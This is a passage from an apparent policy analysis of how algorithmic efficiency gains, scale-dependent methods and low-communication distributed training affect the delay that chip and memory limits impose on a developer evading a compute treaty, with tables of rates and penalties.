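*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a rate of about 2.5× a year, with a 95% range of 1.5× to 7.5×. At that rate, algorithmic progress would offset a 4.3× compute penalty in 19 months. But Tadepalli is studying how much work automated AI researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips, which depends on the compute needed to run models. He gives half the weight to the inference estimate by Gundlach and colleagues.

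The other half is split equally between three training estimates: the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, a study of image recognition, and the part of the gains in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that doesn't depend on the size of the run. Using Tadepalli's method of averaging in logarithms on these three alone gives 1.9× a year and a delay of 26 months. None of them covers the post-training of language models, so this average is probably too low for a developer using current methods.

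Tadepalli's range is also narrower than the evidence supports. Tadepalli uses Ho and colleagues' original confidence interval rather than the much wider recalculated one, and applies the same spread to the third training estimate, which has no published interval. The range leaves out MIRI's estimate, the highest of the recent ones.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests that rates measured up to 2025 may already be out of date. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company's models have improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace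 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speedup, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

METR's figure measures how fast scores rise on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same approach as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Scores can rise because of better algorithms or more compute, so the figure is not a doubling of g. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is similarly overall capability progress at twice the fastest earlier rate, plausibly because of AI, rather than a particular saving in compute.

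The formula C = k·ln F + b gives a rough conversion from faster capability growth to g. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, 0.30 from algorithms and 0.25 from compute. If the total rose 1.9 times as fast, which is METR's more exact estimate, and compute still contributed 0.25, algorithms would have to contribute 0.80. Then g would rise from 6× to more than 100× a year, and the delay for a penalty of 4.3 would fall from 9.8 months to 3.7. With the acceleration of 1.4 for all developers, g would be about 22× and the delay 5.7 months.

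These figures show how sensitive g is to a change in pace, but they are not estimates for an evader. They apply a ratio from one company to a baseline from many, and they assume the effect of compute has stayed the same. An evader would benefit only from methods that had spread beyond Anthropic. The baseline is also uncertain, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the pace of frontier progress had already almost doubled around April 2024. Even so, METR's assessment makes it harder to defend 3× a year as the rate for the next few years, unless a treaty slows research.

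### Whether the penalty or the rate matters more

Ho's range of 2× to 50× reasonably summarizes the uncertainty for training as a whole. With M fixed at 4.3, the delay is 25 months at 2×, 7.6 months at the best guess of 10×, and 4.5 months at 50×.

With g fixed at 10×, M would have to range from 2.4 to 127 to change the delay as much. Overestimating M by less than a factor of two can cause the same error in the delay as using 10× when the true rate is 50×, but an analyst would have to underestimate M by a factor of thirty to match the error from using 10× when the true rate is 2×.

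The table compares the two sources of uncertainty for penalties of different sizes. In the third column, M ranges from half to double the stated value, with a minimum of 1. In the fourth, M is fixed and g varies across Ho's range.

| M | Months at g = 10× | M uncertain by a factor of two | g between 50× and 2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.4 | 0–5.0 | 0.8–4.5 |
| 4.3 | 7.6 | 4.0–11 | 4.5–25 |
| 10 | 12 | 8.4–16 | 7.1–40 |
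| 350 | 31 | 27–34 | 18–101 |

When the penalty is very small, uncertainty about M affects the delay more than uncertainty about g. A regulator who needs to know whether the 16-chip limit hinders a run of 10^24 FLOP should check whether M is really 1.3 or close to 1, because at 1 there is no delay for any g. The two uncertainties have equal effects when M is about 2.7, and above that g matters more. For a penalty of 350, an error of a factor of two in M barely changes the delay.

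For M = 4.3, g accounts for about three quarters of the combined uncertainty in the delay, measured on a logarithmic scale. This assumes that both ranges are 80% intervals and that their errors are independent. Tadepalli reaches a similar result for a different question, whether AI research could accelerate itself without more chips or people. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about that question, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

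Better simulations of evasion would therefore do little to narrow the estimated delay for most of the rules. If experiments narrowed g to between 5× and 20×, the delay for a penalty of 4.3 would be between 6 and 11 months.

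## Whether efficiency gains reach a developer who is short of compute

One value of g may not apply to every developer, mainly because some efficiency gains are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute saving changes with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the progress in pre-training up to 2023 to two such gains.

### Replacing one component at a time

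Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain that estimate, another group of researchers measured each change in method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute would have improved a model as much as the change did.

They first trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, then replaced single components with older versions and compared how much compute each variant needed to reach a total error of 5.3. Most savings were small. Rescaling the model's internal values before, instead of after, each layer's main calculation cut compute by a factor of 1.87. A newer way of encoding word positions cut it by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the non-linear step inside each layer) by 1.17.

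The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings from four newer components predicted a combined saving of 3.55×, but a Transformer without any of them needed only 1.33× as much compute. The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Multiplying the individual savings predicted a total of 21.7×, but the measured saving was 7.9×. Nearly all of this shortfall comes from the same four components. The suggested explanation is that the parts of a modern model suit one another, so an old part does worse in a modern model than it did in an older one. The size of the overlap is uncertain, because the 1.33× figure comes from fitted curves, and comparing individual training runs gives 2.7×.

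An analyst therefore can't estimate g by multiplying the savings reported for individual methods. A real saving of 7.9× would not cancel a penalty of 10, even if the savings reported for each improvement multiply to 21.7×.

### Gains that grow with the training run

In the next experiments, the researchers trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million. They fitted a curve of the form K·C^(−γ), where C is compute, to the excess error of each design. The exponent γ was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the Transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an excess error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. The early-style Transformer, which lacks the four newer components, had an exponent of 0.089, so its curve is almost parallel to the modern one on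 logarithmic axes.

The second scale-dependent gain is a better balance between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues gave influential advice to put most additional compute into larger models, but Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Following the older advice wastes little compute in moderate-sized runs and more in large ones. The size of this gain is calculated from Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla law and assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice.

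The researchers extrapolated both gains to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers saves 352×, the better balance saves 3.7×, and all the scale-independent changes together save 2.6×. The total is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year since 2012. The two scale-dependent gains make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5× short of the 22,000, a gap that better data or many small improvements might fill.

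The largest Transformer run, at 40 tokens per parameter, took about 2×10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation requires the curves to hold over a further factor of about 60,000 in compute. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% moves the total from 3,360× to 485× in one direction or 35,860× in the other. Researchers also know much less about training LSTMs well at scale, and better settings might narrow the gap. The widening from 7.9× to 29× was measured and is much more reliable than the 352×.

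### The cost of a penalty in old-algorithm units

Suppose that newer methods have an efficiency gain of a·C^b over an old algorithm, where C is physical compute and a is a constant. A run with compute C then matches an old-algorithm run with

C × a·C^b = a·C^(1+b)

An evader with a penalty multiplier of M effectively has C/M of compute. Its run matches an old-algorithm run with a·(C/M)^(1+b) of compute, which is smaller by a factor of M^(1+b) than it would be without the penalty. Measured in old-algorithm compute, the penalty is larger than M because the evader loses both compute and part of the efficiency gain.

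With the fitted exponents, an LSTM and a Transformer have the same excess error when C_old^0.067 is proportional to C_new^0.093, so C_old grows as C_new^(0.093/0.067), or C_new^1.39. This makes b about 0.39. A tenfold compute penalty for an evader training a Transformer is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 10^1.39, or about 24, in LSTM compute. The additional factor of 2.4 arises because the Transformer's efficiency gain over the LSTM is smaller in smaller runs.

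If g is also in LSTM units, the formula for the delay becomes

months = 12 × (1 + b) × ln M / ln g

If algorithms improve 3× a year, a compute penalty of 10 then means a delay of 35 months instead of 25. Every delay grows by the same 39%, so the ranking of the hardware rules does not change. This correction is also less sensitive to error than the historical total. If the Transformer's exponent is right and the difference between the exponents is off by 25%, a penalty of 10 reduces effective compute by a factor of between 18 and 34.

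Scale dependence also affects g. The compute of notable models grew about 4.1× a year. With b at 0.39, that growth alone raises the Transformer's gain over the LSTM by a factor of 4.1^0.39, or 1.7, each year, even without new algorithms. An evader with a fixed stock of chips gets none of this increase. If a measured rate of 3× a year includes it, only about 1.7× a year is left for the evader. With both corrections, a penalty of 4.3 takes 44 months to cancel instead of 16, and a penalty of 10 takes 70 instead of 25.

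### Choosing the baseline

These corrections apply to a rate measured against LSTMs, but an evader today already has the Transformer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares both architectures with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The models' efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2×, so the rate of progress is zero with the Transformer as the baseline.

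The right baseline for an evader is the best method it can already use. Between the early-style and modern Transformers, b is only about 0.04, so a penalty of 10 has the effect of a penalty of 11. The correction is therefore large for Ho and colleagues' rate, which is based on models since 2012, and probably small for MIRI's rate, which starts in 2023.

Some evidence from recent models supports a small correction. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related the training compute of 809 models to their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. They found no statistically significant change in the effect of extra compute on scores between late 2022 and early 2025. A large new scale-dependent gain should have increased that effect, though their data cover less than three years.

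Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies as evidence for a larger correction. One puts the gain from mixture-of-experts models at 7× for runs of 10^22 FLOP, and the other puts it at 20× for runs of 10^20, both far above the constant 2× in the reconstruction. The studies disagree about the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute. Reinforcement learning may also work poorly in small models, because training can reward a success only if the model sometimes succeeds. Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that progress does not depend on scale and leaves the question to later work, so its estimate of 6× a year can't show whether that assumption is right.

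Forethought concludes that a cap on training runs would stay effective for longer than efficiency gains of 3× a year suggest, which weakens the case for also banning research. Barnett and Scher argue instead that compute limits need to be paired with research restrictions. Forethought's conclusion holds only if future efficiency gains also depend on scale.

### Compute-dependent methods and DeepSeek-V3

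*Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimates an efficiency gain of 20–50× for the Transformer and 7–11× for mixture-of-experts models. It classes both as compute-dependent, meaning they are most useful in large runs. The methods it classes as compute-independent give much smaller gains, typically about 1.7× each.

The researchers tested some of these methods on models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Two compute-dependent ways of simplifying attention, the operation that relates each token to the others, wasted compute in the smaller model, with compute-equivalent gains of 0.67× and 0.52×. In the larger model they nearly broke even, at 0.93× and 0.96×. The gains rose with model size, as expected, but neither method showed a benefit in these tests. The classification relies on earlier publications for the benefit at larger scale.

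The saving from the compute-independent methods also varied with model size. Three of them together saved 3.5× in the smaller model and only 1.8× in the larger one. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but a gain that shrinks with scale would favour an evader, because b in the formula would be negative and a penalty of M would amount to less than M in old-algorithm units.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* uses DeepSeek-V3 as its main example of progress under a hardware constraint. Training the model took one-eleventh as many chip-hours as training the largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's chief executive said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Josephson (2025), who also worked on *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, notes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most important methods behind the model's efficiency were compute-dependent.

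The example also shows that "short of compute" is relative. DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 4×10^24 FLOP to train, based on its chip-hours and the chips' measured efficiency. Rahman's simulated evader performs 2.7×10^25 operations, nearly seven times as many. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, mixture-of-experts models should bring their largest benefits above 10^23 FLOP, so an evader the size of Rahman's has enough compute to use them.

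Memory is a more serious obstacle. The chips have to hold all 671 billion of DeepSeek-V3's parameters, including those that a given token does not use, but only 91 billion would fit on an unregistered site under the proposed memory limit. An evader who wanted a model like DeepSeek-V3 would have to spread each copy over several sites with slow links between them. A memory limit can therefore prevent an evader from using an efficient method even when they have enough operations to benefit from it.

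### Large savings for modest capabilities

The compute needed for modest capabilities has fallen very quickly. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model to score 15% on MMLU-Pro after a correction for guessing. Among major developers, the compute needed fell about 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. When they included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Both declines happened between January 2023, when the first model passed this score, and March 2025, when the data end, so the rates are at least 5.9× and 59× a year.

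Some evaders may not benefit from all of this fall. Mertens and colleagues list teacher models, the larger models used in distillation, among the possible sources of a developer's advantage. After allowing for differences between companies, they calculate that progress shared by all developers was much slower, at 7.5× between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5× a year.

At the frontier, by contrast, they find that compute explains 80–90% of the performance of the best models, and the top model's compute rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period. The exact share is doubtful because they rely on an outside guess of about 4×10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for the largest known training run. But scaling remained the main factor when they left out all models with guessed figures.

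An experiment described in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* measured progress at a small, fixed scale. The researchers trained models using the published methods and data sets of different years from 2019 to 2025, with at most 10^19 FLOP per run, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. By 2025, better data had reduced the compute needed by 12× and better model designs by 3.7×. The joint improvement was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, which is again less than the product of the two gains, this time only a third of it.

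The researchers suspect that data quality matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. They also think that many design changes mainly made large runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. If they are right, an evader with a small run would get much of the benefit of better data but miss much of the benefit of better designs.

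*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives another figure for a fixed target. Algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to reach GPT-2's error on text by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5× a year.

The table converts these results into delays for a penalty of 4.3, holding either compute or capability fixed in each row. For the first row, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that methods became only about 20 times more efficient in ten years for runs of 10^16 FLOP.

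| Source | What stays fixed | Rate per year | Delay at M = 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Runs of 10^16 FLOP | 1.35× | 58 months |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Runs of up to 10^19 FLOP | 1.57× | 39 months |
| Cunningham and colleagues | GPT-2's error on text | 2.5× | 19 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | A given MMLU-Pro score | 3.5× | 14 months |
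| Mertens and colleagues, major developers | 15% on MMLU-Pro | at least 5.9× | at most 9.8 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, all developers | 15% on MMLU-Pro | at least 59× | at most 4.3 months |

The slowest rates come from controlled tests of pre-training in tiny models. The fastest come from released models, whose developers could fine-tune them, learn from stronger models and choose which benchmarks to target. An evader who can do the same and wants a capability that is already common should expect a short delay. The middle rows are a better guide for an evader who has to train from scratch, although none of these tests used close to 10^25 FLOP.

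### Whether research would turn to small runs

Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what strong scale dependence could mean:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the available algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only while A is below T. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² until compute grows. For an evader at that limit, a penalty of 10 would reduce capability by a factor of 100, the same loss that the earlier formula gives when b = 1. Waiting for better algorithms would never make up for that loss.

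They doubt that this must hold in the future. Developers may have found methods that favour large runs because their compute was growing, which gave them little reason to look for methods that suit a fixed amount. Academic researchers with few chips already do some work of that kind, and more researchers might turn to it under a lasting shortage. Barnett also considers it plausible that strict compute caps would shift research towards methods that need less compute to develop and use.

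This could weaken a treaty that limits training runs but leaves research legal. Researchers who obeyed the cap would have a strong reason to get more out of small runs, and an evader could use whatever they published. Historical rates of progress at fixed compute would then be too low as forecasts.

An evader could hardly do this research alone. In Barnett's catalogue of innovations, the operations used in the original experiments grew 2.53× a year, while computing power per dollar grew only about 1.3× a year. If that continues, a typical innovation will take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028. All the operations Rahman's evader needs to train its model would be enough for only about 27 such innovations. A quarter of the catalogued innovations needed almost no operations, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and can be tested without a full training run. But several of these needed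 many chips at once. The experiments for ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Scale-dependent methods are also hard to recognise in small tests. The attention methods wasted compute at 50 million parameters, so a developer who tested them only at that size would have thought they had failed. According to Josephson, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments are now near frontier scale. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Sites with 16 chips each are at or below the bottom of that range, so an evader would probably depend on other developers to find out which methods work at scale.

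### Developers with unequal methods

Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for compute and release date, the most efficient companies needed up to 61 times less compute than small developers to reach the same MMLU-Pro score. Among the major developers, the advantage ranged from 2.3 times for DeepSeek to about 60 times for Microsoft and Nvidia.

These figures are a poor way to rank companies by technical skill. The estimated advantages of DeepSeek and OpenAI are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and a company that trains small models for this type of exam will look very efficient. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times more efficient than those at the 10th. Fine-tuning and specialisation probably explain part of that spread, but some of it may be luck. A company that trains many models can release the best one, while an evader may have enough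 chips to train only one.

The differences are nevertheless large compared with the penalties of some hardware rules. If efficiency improves 3× a year, an evader whose methods are five times less efficient than a leader's is 18 months behind, slightly more than the 16 months from the 16-chip limit. A 61-fold gap would put the evader 45 months behind. M should not include this gap, because the evader would have the same inferior methods without the rule. The gap does lengthen the time the evader needs to match a leading developer, by an amount that depends on who the evader is. A government that recruits experienced researchers from a leading company might start with nearly the best methods, whereas a small group would have to rely on published ones. Mertens and colleagues conclude that methods may spread more slowly than many people assume.

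## Whether the penalty stays the same as runs grow and methods improve

The delay formula uses one value of M for each hardware rule. But in Rahman's simulation of the 16-chip limit, M grows from 1.3 for the smallest run to about 180 for the largest. Judging by published training runs, better methods also seem to be reducing the penalty over time.

### The penalty at seven sizes of run

The table lists the cheapest run Rahman found for each of seven compute targets, all with links of 100 megabits per second. The fourth column includes only the drift between copies (η) and the imbalance between model size and data (χ). The fifth adds the time chips spend waiting, calculated from the number of sites using the same assumptions as before.

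| Target, in local-equivalent compute | Sites | Hardware cost | 1/(η × χ) | M including waiting | Months at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (3.3×10^24) | 7 | $6.3 million | 1.7 | 1.7 | 6 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $30.7 million | 4.3 | 4.3 | 16 |
| GPT-4 (2.1×10^25) | 101 | $91.3 million | 10.5 | 10.5 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (3.8×10^25) | 625 | $441 million | 20 | 20 | 33 |
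| GPT-5 (6.6×10^25) | 2,880 | $2.32 billion | 8.1 | 120 | 52 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.80 billion | 12 | 180 | 57 |

The two largest runs have a smaller penalty than the run at the scale of Llama 3.1-405B when judged by η and χ alone, but they need five to eight times as many sites and cost five to nine times as much. With thousands of sites, a model that fits on one site would get far more data than it can use well, so these two runs spread each copy over a pair of sites and synchronise every 3 steps instead of every 19. This raises η from 0.15 to about 0.4 but leaves the chips idle, as in the 10-megabit run at 10^25 FLOP. The chips do useful work only about a fifteenth as much of the time as in the five smaller runs.

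Hardware costs support the figures that include waiting. Between the smallest and largest runs, which both use sites with 16 H100s, the cost per unit of quality-adjusted compute rises about 150-fold and M rises about 140-fold.

Because M rises so steeply, extra hardware adds little quality-adjusted compute. Going from 7 sites to 34 multiplies the cost by five but quality-adjusted compute by only 1.9, which algorithms improving 3× a year would match in 7 months. Going from 625 sites to 4,706 costs another $3.4 billion and multiplies quality-adjusted compute by about 1.75, equal to 6 months of algorithmic progress at that rate.

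The delay therefore depends on how much hardware the evader has. It is 16 months with 34 sites, but an evader with 7 sites is 6 months behind an unhindered developer with the same number of chips, though both are further from the frontier.

### Beyond the experiments

Rahman extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published run that used methods of this kind, Covenant-72B, took 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about 1/56 as much as the 34-site run. Rahman considers the finding that evaders could exceed the legal thresholds robust, but warns that the exact values above 10^26 FLOP are substantially uncertain.

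In one pessimistic case in the simulation, compressing the data that passes between sites does more harm than expected. For runs that spread each copy over eight sites, this cuts quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites by 49%, which nearly doubles M and adds about 7 months at 3× a year. The two largest runs in the table spread each copy over only two sites and should lose less.

This case does not test the loss from having many copies, which matters more in most of the runs. Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a loss of 1.5× for every eightfold increase in copies, gives 3.5× for the 625 sites of the Llama-sized run, while Rahman's η implies 6.6×. At 3.5×, M would be about 11 instead of 20, and the delay would be 7 months shorter. For the largest run, which has 2,353 copies, Rahman's η gives the smaller loss, 2.5× compared with 4.5× from the rule of thumb.

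The underlying experiments also leave open how fast the loss shrinks as models grow. In the tests by Charles and colleagues, training with eight copies instead of one was equivalent to losing a factor of about 2 in compute at 90 million parameters and 1.35 at 2.4 billion, if their own fitted curve is used for the conversion. They described the trend in two ways:

- **A separate curve for each number of copies.** These curves imply that four copies match ordinary training at roughly 4 billion parameters, and eight copies at roughly 10 billion.
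- **One formula for all numbers of copies.** This gives eight copies a fixed penalty of about 1.6×, however large the model.

Their largest tests fall between these two predictions. With four copies, the error was 0.26% higher than in ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters, 0.27% higher at 4 billion and 0.29% higher at 10 billion. The gap was small but had stopped shrinking. For the two larger models, Charles and colleagues predicted the best training settings from smaller runs instead of searching for them, which may account for part of the gap. Rahman assumes that the penalty keeps shrinking with model size, and these results only weakly support that assumption.

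A shortage of text could raise M for the largest runs. Rahman allows for tens of trillions of unique tokens, already more than developers have assembled from the open web. But the operations and model size in the 10^26 run imply about 235 trillion tokens, sixteen times the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek-V3. The Llama-sized run would need about 166 trillion. An evader would have to repeat much of the text, and M does not include the resulting loss in efficiency.

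### Evidence that the penalty is falling

Covenant-72B led Rahman to raise the simulator's default compression from 16-fold to 150-fold, which favours the evader. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that participants compressed their updates more than 146-fold and that their chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. The computing share for INTELLECT-1, a model a seventh of the size, was 82%. The waiting factor W thus fell from 1.22 to 1.06 despite the larger model.

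That change alone probably has a large effect on M, although Rahman gives no figure for it. With 16-fold compression, a link of 100 megabits per second carries as many updates as an 11-megabit link does with 150-fold compression. In the simulated runs at 10^25 FLOP, M is 11 at 30 megabits per second and about 260 at 10 megabits. Under the old assumption of 16-fold compression, M at 100 megabits might therefore have been between 11 and 260 instead of 4.3, and the delay between 26 and 61 months instead of 16. This comparison is rough because it ignores traffic other than updates.

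Covenant-72B is weaker evidence about the quality of the finished model. It scored 67.1% on the MMLU exam, against 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which used 1.75 times as much compute. It scored about four points lower than LLaMA-2-70B on two tests of common sense, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Rahman treats the match between the two models as confirmation of the simulator's predictions, but LLaMA-2-70B came out in 2023, more than two and a half years before Covenant-72B. If general methods and data improved 3× a year over that period, Covenant-72B could have had a penalty of about 10 and still matched it. Lidin and colleagues also caution that their comparisons are not fully controlled, because the models differ in data and training recipe.

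In a comparison by Epoch AI, INTELLECT-1 has about the same estimated capability as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute. This suggests the penalty is small, but Qwen2.5-Coder specialises in programming and the comparison covers only one pair of models.

Memory may also become less of an obstacle. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8.6-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens by 330 machines, each holding only a slice of the model. Most of the machines had consumer chips and home internet connections. The network processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing capacity as a conventional H100 cluster, which gives a W of about 1.6, and the finished model was nearly as good as a centrally trained one. The run stayed productive even though machines joined 669 times and left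 607 times.

A method that divides models efficiently would weaken a memory limit. Waiting (W) multiplies the penalty (M) by 15 in the two largest simulated runs. If W fell to 1.6 in the 10^26 run, M would drop from 180 to 19 and the delay from 57 months to 32. This is speculative, because the model trained by Avraham and colleagues had about a twentieth as many parameters and used about a ten-thousandth as many operations.

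Google's latest work reports little or no loss of performance when training is split among a few large groups of chips. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided training among eight groups that did not wait for one another. At 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, the models did about as well on benchmarks as ordinarily trained ones. With 16 groups, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 54.5% on text tests and 33.6% on image tests, compared with 55.1% and 38.2% for ordinary training. In a separate test, eight groups spread across the United States trained a 12-billion-parameter model about as fast as they would have in one data centre. Ordinary training over the same links was 10 to 20 times slower.

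The gap also closed with more data. With eight groups, the 2-billion-parameter model scored slightly below the ordinary one on text when trained on 26 billion tokens (54.4% against 55.1%) and slightly above it when trained on 1.3 trillion (64.9% against 64.5%). The larger run used 650 tokens per parameter, almost the same ratio as the Llama-sized simulated run, so Rahman's η may be too pessimistic for the runs in which χ is worst. The evidence is thin, since the differences are within normal variation between training runs and Charles and colleagues saw no such improvement with up to 16 times the usual amount of data.

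Better ways of combining the copies help most when there are many copies, which is also when the simulated penalties are highest. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique for merging separately fine-tuned models. In tests with up to 128 copies, the adapted method beat standard DiLoCo by a margin that grew with the number of copies, and it closed much of the gap to ordinary training. But the 128-copy tests used a model with 178 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the simulated ones. Douillard and colleagues tried the original merging technique in their own system, where it did worse than simple averaging. They use a different way of averaging, which raised the text score from 52.7% to 54.5% with 16 groups and made little difference with eight.

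Growth in the size of training runs is separate from progress in methods. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20× a year since 2020, against 5× for frontier runs, but were still about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. If both trends held, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI considers that unlikely because of the number of chips needed. It expects that networks have room to grow another 30- to 3,000-fold, based on past volunteer computing projects and the value of Bitcoin's hardware. This forecast is for projects that recruit openly. A hidden evader could not do that, but a government or rich company could buy chips instead.

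### When the penalty falls too

Let h be the factor by which better methods shrink the penalty each year. After t years the evader needs M × C / (g^t × h^t), so the delay becomes

months = 12 × ln M / (ln g + ln h)

Only improvements that help evaders more than unhindered developers belong in h. Better training data helps both and belongs in g. Some work on low-communication training helps large lawful developers more than evaders. In a simulation by Douillard and colleagues with 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, dividing the chips into eight groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 58% to 88%. An evader with a few dozen sites gains much less from this, so at that scale the penalty relative to a lawful developer could grow.

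Nobody seems to have published an estimate of h, but the two internet runs give a crude one for waiting time. INTELLECT-1 took about 8.3 minutes per synchronisation. If that time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a model the size of Covenant-72B would take an hour. At Covenant-72B's pace, the 100 steps between synchronisations would take 67 minutes, so W would be 1.9 instead of the actual 1.06. The reports on the two runs appeared about 15 months apart, so this improvement corresponds to an h of about 1.6. The estimate rests on only two runs and ignores any change in learning efficiency.

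The table shows how h changes the delay for a penalty of 4.3.

| h per year | g = 1.5× a year | g = 3× a year | g = 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant penalty) | 43 months | 16 months | 7.6 months |
| 1.5 | 22 months | 12 months | 6.5 months |
| 2 | 16 months | 9.8 months | 5.8 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 8.0 months | 5.1 months |

A falling penalty shortens the delay most when general progress is slow. If a treaty reduced g to 1.5× but low-communication methods kept improving at 2× a year, the delay would be 16 months instead of 43. That is the same delay as with unrestricted research and a constant penalty. Restrictions on algorithmic research would therefore have to cover low-communication training. Such restrictions may be hard to justify to companies that use it for lawful purposes, such as coping with broken chips.

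M can't fall below 1, because at 1 the evader has no disadvantage. This limit never affects the waiting time, since general progress makes up the remaining penalty before M reaches 1. It does affect the lag between an evader and an unhindered developer with the same number of chips. If h is 1.5, a penalty of 4.3 disappears after 3.6 years, and so does the lag.

### Better chips, larger budgets and the longest useful run

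Cheaper chips and larger budgets also increase an evader's compute, so the formula includes their growth rates as well as g. Rahman uses two sets of annual growth rates, one for current conditions and one for a treaty that slows progress without stopping it. The last two rows of the table are calculated from those rates, with M constant at 4.3.

| | Current conditions | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
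| Algorithms | 3× | 1.5× |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.37× | 1.06× |
| Spending | 3.5× | 1.03× |
| Time to make up a penalty of 4.3 | 6.6 months | 35 months |
| Longest useful training run | 4.5 months | 740 days |

The 6.6-month estimate assumes that the evader's budget grows as fast as a leading developer's. This favors the evader, because spending 3.5 times as much each year requires ever more sites and suppliers. If the budget stays constant but chips keep getting cheaper, the delay under current conditions is 12 months. Under the treaty, a constant budget raises the delay only from 35 months to 38, because spending grows slowly anyway. Algorithmic progress accounts for about four fifths of the total growth rate under the treaty. If the treaty slowed growth in chips and spending but algorithms still improved 3× a year, the delay would be only 15 months.

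The same growth rates limit how long a training run is worth continuing. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting later leaves less time to train, but the developer begins with better chips, better methods and more money. If these advantages together grow at a continuous rate G, the effective compute of a run of length T that ends on that date is proportional to T × e^(−GT). This is largest when

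T = 1/G, with G = ln(algorithm growth) + ln(chip growth) + ln(spending growth)

Under current conditions, G is 2.67 per year, so the longest useful run, T, is about 4.5 months. Under the treaty, G is 0.49 per year and T is 740 days, the length of all the simulated runs. A penalty of M causes a delay of T × ln M, so a penalty of 2.7 always causes a delay as long as the longest useful run.

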